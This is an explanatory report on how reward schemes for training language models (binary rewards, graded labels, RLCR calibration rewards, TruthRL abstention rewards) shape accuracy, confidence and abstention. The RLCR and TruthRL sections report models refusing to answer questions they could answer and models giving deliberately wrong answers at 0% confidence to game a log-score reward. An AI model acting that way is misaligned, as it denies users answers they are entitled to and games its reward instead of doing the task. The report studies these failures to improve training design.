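# Graded confidence labels and a "disputed" category in place of right-or-wrong rewards for AI training

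## What a binary truth reward does, and four proposed replacements

A binary truth reward is a score that developers use to train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model's answer scores 1 if it matches an answer on file and 0 if it does not. This works well for arithmetic, where each question has one right answer that a program can check, but less well for questions on which studies conflict or experts disagree. The answer on file gives only one side, so a response that accurately describes the disagreement scores 0. The four proposed alternatives replace the answer on file with a probability, put disputed questions in a separate category, require several sources to agree before an answer counts as right, or reward an accurate account of the evidence.

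### How a reward changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model generates responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical score, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

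*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, describes a common method in which the program samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25. Each right answer scores 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer scores 0.25 below it and becomes less likely. If one of the six unrewarded responses was "the evidence doesn't settle this", it also scores 0.25 below the average and becomes less likely.

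The reward score usually comes from a verifier or a preference judgment. A verifier is a program, or another model, that compares the response with a reference label, the verdict or answer on file for that prompt. When there is no such label, developers use preference judgment, in which a person or a model picks the better of two responses. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the standard version into four steps: people rank possible outputs, developers combine the rankings (for example, by majority rule), they use the result to build a reward model that can score any new output, and that score drives the reinforcement learning.

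*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how the developer divided its prompts. The reinforcement learning set for the model's reasoning version held 104,869 prompts: 30,186 in mathematics, 30,186 that test whether a response follows explicit constraints, 23,110 in programming and 21,387 in general chat. For mathematics, a program cleans up the answer, compares it with the reference and returns 1 or 0. For chat, another language model scores the response's quality from 0 to 1, sometimes using a reference response. Some chat prompts come from a collection of real conversations that includes political debates. When a prompt from that collection asks a contested question, the language model therefore scores the response's quality but does not label how well the evidence supports its claims.

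The Chinese company StepFun separated prompts with checkable answers from the rest more strictly. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on its model of that name, a judge model handles prompts without a checkable answer by estimating how likely a response is to beat a fixed comparison response. For the scientific data, the developers kept only "unambiguous questions with unique, determinable solutions", which excludes questions on which good studies conflict.

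Developers have practical reasons to use a verifier wherever possible. A rule-based verifier returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, and a model in training finds fewer loopholes in it than in a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, gives the working rule that developers should make a task verifiable if they possibly can. When a question is contested, this rule puts some pressure on them to choose one side and record it as the correct answer.

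### What a guess earns

The expected reward for a guess is the probability that it matches the reference label, so if a model's best guess has a 30% chance of matching, it earns 0.3 on average. The table shows what five responses to the same question would earn from a strict verifier that checks only the final answer.

| Response | Chance of a match | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It is X." | 30% | 0.3 |
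| "It is certainly X." | 30% | 0.3 |
| "It is X, but I am only 30% sure." | 30% | 0.3 |
| "It is X, Y or Z." | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 |

Under a binary truth reward, guessing scores better on average than hedging or abstaining (declining to answer because the model does not know), even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state this formally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a grader binary if it gives only scores of 0 and 1 and gives 0 to every abstention. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. For example, when the question asks for a birthday, "September 30" can earn the point but "sometime in autumn" cannot. They were writing mainly about the tests developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies when the score is a training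 reward.

The first three rows of the table show a separate problem, which is that stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the binary reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani described the result to MIT News in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026): "So the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

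Penalizing errors can make abstaining better than guessing. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analyze a scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. If L is 1, the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better. Guessing is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The scheme still needs a reference label to identify errors.

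### Scoring a stated probability

A developer can also ask the model for a probability and score that. The basic idea is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a model gives 200 answers at 70% confidence and 140 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. On a set of yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes, a model that always answers "yes, 50%" is perfectly calibrated but gives the reader no information about which answers are yes.

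The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. If its answer has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.70. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between probability and outcome, the model would do better by understating its confidence, since reporting 30% would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 0% would give 0.30.

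Damani and colleagues built a training method, RLCR, that subtracts the Brier score from the binary reward. This penalizes false confidence but does not correct for a reference label that is itself too confident.

### Three meanings of "uncertain"

People call a question uncertain for different reasons, and the reason affects what a good response looks like.

Sometimes a model's training text lacks the answer to a question. For example, "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" has one correct answer, so a reference label is easy to write, but a model whose training text lacks the date can only guess. "I don't know" is a good response in this case.

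Sometimes the evidence conflicts, as it does on whether a glass of wine a day protects the heart. Many studies that followed drinkers and abstainers for years found less heart disease among the light drinkers. Studies that use genetic differences to separate the effect of alcohol from the habits that go with it have mostly not found the benefit. A model could describe all of these studies correctly and still have no settled answer to give. "I don't know" would be a poor response, since the model has a good deal to report.

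People can also disagree because their values differ. Two people who agree on every relevant fact can still disagree about whether the law should allow assisted dying. It is hard to say what a label of 60% would mean here. It could record the share of a population in favour, but that would describe public opinion without answering the question. Coyne distinguishes annotators (the people who rate outputs) who supply evidence about a fact from those who settle a matter by authority, without claiming to have found the correct answer. Only the second role fits such a question.

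Many questions mix facts and values. Whether a city should add fluoride to its water depends partly on what studies show about dose and harm, and partly on how much weight a person gives to individual consent.

The technical literature makes some of these distinctions, but usually not all of them. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) lists four forms of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and a general remainder. It has no separate category for differences in values. Ambiguity is a useful addition, because the remedy for a vague question is to ask what the user meant. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an older statistical division between uncertainty in the model and uncertainty in the data, the latter meaning ambiguity, randomness or noise that nothing can resolve. The wine question fits neither category well, because the conflict in the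 evidence is not a gap in the model's knowledge, yet a large enough trial might resolve it.

A single confidence number can hide the difference between having little evidence and having conflicting evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that measures how strongly the evidence supports a condition and how strongly it contradicts it, then bases confidence on the margin between the two scores. The margin is zero when both scores are 0.05, which means there is almost no evidence, and also when both are 0.8, which means there is strong evidence on each side. The paper calls these states ignorance and disagreement, and leaves separating them to future work. Kalai and colleagues (2025) similarly concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete.

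### Four replacements

**Graded labels.** A graded label is a reference label that gives a probability or level of confidence instead of true or false. The claim about wine might be labeled 0.3, and the verifier would reward a model for stating a probability close to 0.3.

Two similar techniques also use grading, but neither represents uncertainty in the label itself. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing training objectives for stated confidence score it against binary correctness labels, so only the model's confidence is graded. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) offers a "graded" reward that gives partial credit for answers close to a reference answer.

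Suppose the evidence for a claim warrants 70% confidence. If the claim is labelled "true", the Brier score is best when the model assigns it a probability of 100%, so repeated training on that claim pushes the model towards certainty. If the label is 0.7, the squared gap between the label and the model's probability is smallest at 70%. Binary labels can produce the same result, but only across many similar claims of which 70% turn out to be true. The average penalty for a stated probability q is then 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which equals (q − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is lowest at 70%. Forecasting can supply these true-or-false outcomes, since most forecast events either happen or don't, but a scientific dispute may run for decades without producing one.

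Coyne observes that developers can pass on annotators' answers to a yes-or-no question either as a single verdict or as the percentage who said yes. That percentage can differ from the probability that the claim is true. If ten experts are each 70% sure of a claim, they may all vote yes, producing a figure of 100% for a claim that none of them considers settled.

**A disputed class.** Claims are labeled "disputed" when good evidence or qualified judges conflict. The verifier gives no right-or-wrong reward for these claims, and raters make preference judgments instead. But raters may prefer the side they already agree with.

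An **agreement threshold** requires several sources to agree before anyone labels a claim settled. The threshold might be nine experts out of ten, or agreement among people who usually disagree. It determines which claims get a binary label, so it needs a second rule for claims that don't meet it.

**Rewards for describing the evidence.** Under the last proposal, the verifier checks whether a response accurately reports the evidence, including its conflicts, and rewards it if it does. "Wine protects the heart" may have no usable label, but someone can check the literature to see whether "studies of drinkers tend to find a benefit and genetic studies mostly do not."

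### What a full specification contains

Telling a developer to "use graded labels" leaves most of the reward scheme unspecified. The mathematics reward in *Olmo 3* is definite on four points: published problem sets supply the answers, each problem has one answer, a response must be mathematically equivalent to it, and the reward is 1 or 0. A replacement must be equally definite on those points, and must also specify what happens when the sources of its labels disagree and what happens when they revise their judgments. The following sections assess every scheme on these six points, using the wine claim for an invented example of each.

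1. **Who assigns the label.** A panel of twelve heart specialists and epidemiologists does so, after reading the same set of studies.
2. **On what scale.** Each panellist gives a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and the label is the median.
3. **With what threshold.** A median of at least 90% or at most 10% counts as settled, provided that no panellist is more than 20 points away from it.
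4. **By what reward formula.** The model states a probability and earns 1 minus the squared gap between that probability and the label.
5. **What happens to disputed items.** If the panellists' estimates span more than 50 points, the claim leaves the verifier and goes to preference judgment, with instructions to rate how fairly a response reports the evidence.
6. **How labels are revised.** The panel votes again every two years, or sooner if a large trial reports, and the developers stop training on the old label. Even fields with clear right answers need some rule of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, are wrong.

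## Scoring stated confidence in the RLCR experiments

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) changes ordinary training less than any of the four replacements do. It keeps the true-or-false reference label and the verifier, but the reward also scores the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first posted the method in July 2025 and revised the paper in May 2026, after ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted it.

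### The reward, step by step

Under RLCR the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The verifier checks the answer as usual. The reward is then

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is the binary reward of 1 or 0. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

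| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The expected reward is p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to 2pq − q², or equivalently p² − (q − p)². The squared gap (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence is p.

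Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate has a 30% chance of being right and another has 20%, the expected rewards are 0.09 and 0.04. This needed proving because a reward for calibration might have favored answers that are certain to be wrong, given at 0% confidence. Under RLCR such an answer earns 0, less than the expected reward for any answer that has some chance of being right and is given with honest confidence.

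For the same reason, RLCR does not train a model to abstain. "I don't know" at 0% confidence also scores 0, so a guess with an accurate confidence is still the better response. In one example, Damani and colleagues asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (the answer is Annick Bricaud). The RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, and a model trained on the binary reward gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR formula would subtract about 0.06 for the first response and 1 for the second.

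Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, connect rewards of this kind to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues analyzed. Each penalty sets a threshold t, and a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t. Suppose each threshold belongs to a different user, and scores are scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. A model with confidence q should then answer every user whose threshold is below q. Summed over those thresholds, the scores are q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, and doubling these gives the RLCR reward exactly. In effect, RLCR trains a model to serve users with every possible tolerance for error, and each user decides whether the stated confidence is high enough.

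### Why the scoring rule must be bounded

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Another, the log score, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On its own, it also rewards accurate confidence, but when a developer adds it to the correctness reward, a model can get a higher total reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, earns 1 + ln 0.5 = 0.31 if it is right and ln 0.5 = −0.69 if it is wrong, for an average of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns ln 1 = 0.

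A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence q to rule this out. Under RLCR it earns 2q more, which is never negative. Under the log score the difference is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below about 27% and falls without limit as q approaches 0. A bigger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but cannot remove it. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded scoring rule, and a bonus at least as large as the maximum difference between the penalty on a right answer and the penalty on a wrong one at the same q. For the Brier score that maximum is 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is the smallest that meets the requirement.

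At 0% confidence, a right answer earns the same as a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that this overlap in rewards may make learning sensitive to the mix of training questions, and proposes a reward in which right answers earn at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0.

A bounded rule can still fail if the bonus is too small. Tan and colleagues show this by doubling the weight on the Brier score, so that an accurately labeled answer earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. For the log score, the corresponding threshold is about 65%.

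Damani and colleagues first looked for this failure in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. With the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. This did not happen on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, where accuracy was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

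Tan and colleagues did find it in ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems from DeepMath and on two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, they randomly removed two of the source paragraphs, so some questions lost the information needed to answer them. The table shows the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Original HotpotQA |
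|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness and log score | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |

On modified HotpotQA, the relative losses were largest on the hard questions, where an honest attempt has the lowest expected reward. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the original HotpotQA, where the model was right about two-thirds of the time, the same rewards caused almost no loss. Damani and colleagues also think the outcome depends on the data and the model's size.

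The log score is usable with a smaller weight. When Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems stayed at 53%. They also suggest restricting stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%, which limits how large the penalty can get.

Removing the correctness bonus is much worse. Both groups tried rewarding calibration alone, and accuracy fell to roughly zero each time. Damani and colleagues started from a model already trained to answer correctly, and it still ended up giving empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence.

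### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family, for their main experiments. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the text often didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

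The RLCR experiments compared RLCR with the untrained model, binary-reward training, and several ways of estimating confidence after binary training. The most competitive of these was a second language model, trained as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answer was right.

The main measure in the RLCR experiments was expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. An error of 0 means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

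| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The fall from 0.37 to 0.03 is large partly because the binary-reward model was very badly calibrated. It stated close to 100% confidence on almost every question, so its calibration error equaled its error rate of 37%. Its confidence also didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The binary-reward model scored 0.50 and RLCR scored 0.69.

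The drop in accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1% is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The results for mathematics were less favorable to RLCR. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). On other subjects, the RLCR model trained on mathematics was right 50.9% of the time, against 52.5% for the model trained with the binary reward. The abstract in the ICLR listing says "no loss in accuracy", but the revised paper uses the more cautious phrase "maintaining strong accuracy".

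The calibration errors behind the 0.21 average on the six other datasets varied widely. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an error of only 0.06 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, its error was 0.34, though the binary-reward model's was 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration worse, with an error of 0.30 against 0.09. Both models got about 90% of those questions right, so the binary-reward model's uniformly high confidence happened to be nearly accurate, while RLCR's confidence was far too low.

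Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the binary-reward model was asked to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model told to skip the analysis had an error of only 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens as the full version.

RLCR models can also assign inconsistent confidence to different answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question and added up the confidence given to each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than the binary-reward model's total did.

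The gains are smaller on some newer models. With Qwen3-8B, Damani and colleagues reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train the same model on mathematics. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

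Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model produces. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses stated a confidence below 50%, so low numbers rarely had a chance to earn a reward. Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples with confidence levels spread evenly across the scale. Model size may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR with training models to answer or abstain according to a required accuracy stated in the prompt. Calibration was similar at 4 billion parameters, but at 30 billion the RLCR model was more often overconfident.

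### Five scoring rules as rewards for forecasting

The log score is safer in forecasting, because the question fixes the event and the model supplies only a probability, so it cannot choose a wrong answer. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compared five proper scoring rules as training rewards in this setting.

Turtel and colleagues built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and kept 965 of them for testing. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices up at least 4% over the year. The model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, received summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date and gave a probability. Once the outcome was known, the scoring rule alone determined the reward. They changed only this rule, keeping the data, the number of training steps and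 the other settings the same.

Besides the log and Brier scores, they tested the spherical score and two members of the beta family, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

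| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

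For scale, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.204.

In a single training run per rule, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and ranking score, and the log-trained model had the best log score and calibration error. Turtel and colleagues then ran the log and Brier versions three times each. On average, the log version was slightly ahead on the Brier score as well (0.1651 against 0.1662), the two tied on ranking, and the log version kept its lead on calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). The researchers still estimated that the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained ones had less random variation.

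For a developer, choosing between the log and Brier scores looks much less important than deciding to train on one of them. Beta(8,8) was clearly weaker, probably because most of the events were unlikely and it puts little weight on low probabilities. However, all five versions used the same settings, and some of the rules might do better with settings tuned for them.

### When the reference label records only one side

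RLCR defines three of the six points in a full specification. Published datasets supply the labels, each label is a single answer that a response either matches or doesn't, and the reward formula is exact. But it treats every question as settled, with no agreement threshold, no procedure for disputed items and no rule for revising labels. The related experiments also leave out hard cases. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors by the verifier can destabilize training. Turtel and colleagues dropped events whose outcome was not clear-cut, and Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of right answers.

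RLCR rewards a model for stating the probability that its answer matches the reference label. This is also the probability that the answer is true if the label is reliable, but the two probabilities can be very different on a contested question.

Suppose experts split 60 to 40 on a claim, and the label always records the majority view. A model that has learned from its training text which view is more common will match the label every time. For that model p is 1, so it does best by stating 100% confidence, which earns a reward of 1. Stating 60%, which would describe the experts accurately, earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Training would push the model towards 100% even if the split were 51 to 49.

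A model that is unsure which side has the majority will state less than 100% confidence, but that number still won't measure how strong the evidence is. If the model can pick the majority side nine times out of ten, it scores best by stating 90%, whether the experts are split 60 to 40 or 95 to 5.

The usual tests would not reveal the problem. Calibration error compares stated confidence with the same labels, so a model that always gives the majority view at 100% confidence would get a perfect score of 0. The problem comes from the labels, not the scoring rule. If each label instead recorded the view of one expert picked at random, the majority answer would match 60% of the time, and the same RLCR formula would reward a confidence of 60%.

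One of Damani and colleagues' examples shows, on a small scale, how matching a label differs from being right. They asked the RLCR model for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas after removing the paragraphs that gave it, and the model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and the verifier for this dataset requires an exact match, so "French" counts as wrong. The low confidence is a good estimate of the chance of matching that phrase, but many readers would take it as doubt about whether Sernas was French.

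Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of majority labels directly in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They adjusted the confidence of already trained classifiers rather than testing reinforcement learning, but the adjustment has the same target as RLCR's confidence score. In an artificial example, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items, and every label recorded the majority answer. A standard adjustment reduced calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it against the annotators' individual answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

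They found the same pattern in real judgments. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each of 3,113 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two language classifiers adjusted to the majority label still had calibration errors of 10.6% and 11.6% against the spread of human answers. When they were adjusted instead to one randomly chosen person's answer for each pair, the errors were 2.8% and 3.2%.

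## Rewards for saying "I don't know" in TruthRL and later work

Letting the model decline to answer, and scoring that as a third outcome, is a simpler change to the binary reward than adding RLCR's confidence score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It was first posted in September 2025. Several groups have since built on it, and some found that the same reward can teach a model to abstain on everything.

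### When answering pays

TruthRL uses the penalty scheme that Kalai and colleagues analyzed for tests. A wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 50%.

If a correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and an error loses c points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is above c/(1 + c), so with c = 3 the threshold is 75%. The model should then give an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, which scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, but abstain if the chance is 70%, because the average score would be 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2.

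Kalai and colleagues also proposed telling the model the threshold t in the prompt and charging t/(1 − t) for an error. (Their 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, a misprint for 3 that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

Changing the reward for abstaining also moves the threshold for answering. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −1 and an abstention scores a, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct, p, is above (1 + a)/2. Setting a to 0.5 raises the threshold to 75%, and setting it to −0.5 lowers it to 25%.

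Describing the penalty in a prompt had little effect on the leading models of 2025. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven of them that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even when their error rates were above 10%.

### How the other sampled answers change the value of abstaining

TruthRL compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same question. An abstention always earns 0, but whether training makes abstention more likely depends on the rewards for the other responses in the group. The table shows three groups of eight responses, with two abstentions in each group.

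| Other six responses | Average reward | Right answer, relative to average | Abstention, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 2 wrong | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 6 wrong | −0.75 | none | +0.75 | −0.25 |

Abstaining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group. The group therefore gives a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right, so nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer. If errors and abstentions earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from a group that contained only those two.

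A model can't learn abstention from groups of answers that contain no abstentions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report this problem with Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model. The model abstained on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and on none afterwards. When they first fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", it went on to abstain on 39% of the problems.

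The standard version of the method also divides each gap by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which can cancel the effect of the penalty the developer chose. Suppose seven responses abstain and one answers. After the division, the answer scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 3. Answering therefore breaks even at a 50% chance of being right, although a penalty of 3 should set the threshold at 75%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this happens whenever answers become rare enough within the groups.

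### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, and the truthfulness score is accuracy minus that rate. The table gives averages over the four sets for tests in which the models also received retrieved documents.

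| Model | Training reward | Accuracy | Hallucination | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | −16.4 |
| Llama | Right or wrong only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 |
| Llama | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | −7.9 |
| Qwen | Right or wrong only | 47.9% | 50.1% | −2.3 |
| Qwen | TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 23.1 |

For Llama on CRAG alone, hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5%, while the model trained with only right-or-wrong rewards answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

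The truthfulness score is the TruthRL reward averaged over the test questions, so it was likely to favor the model trained on that reward. The other columns show that, compared with training on right or wrong alone, TruthRL lowered accuracy by 8 points on Llama and 10 on Qwen, and lowered the rate of wrong answers by 29 and 36 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error harms the user.

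Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions at a reward of −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. Truthfulness was highest at a reward of 0, as expected from how the score is defined.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for errors instead. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. At nonzero penalties, these models scored better than an RLCR-style model that answered only when its stated confidence was high enough.

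### How a model comes to abstain on everything

On logic puzzles, the same method failed at a penalty of 20, where a smaller Qwen model abstained on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on 10% by step 300.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that TruthRL's +1, 0, −1 reward can cause this collapse. When they used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions in batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

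They traced the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these made up most of the groups that affected how often the model abstained. Abstentions score above average in every such group, so they become more likely, even on questions that the model could have answered. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

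Che and colleagues tested how far refusal spreads. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model used its first token to either answer or refuse. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only.

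A developer watching the average reward could miss the failure, because the reward rises towards 0 as the model stops making errors. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting version, but Che and colleagues showed that its corrective effect weakens as the probability of answering approaches zero. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

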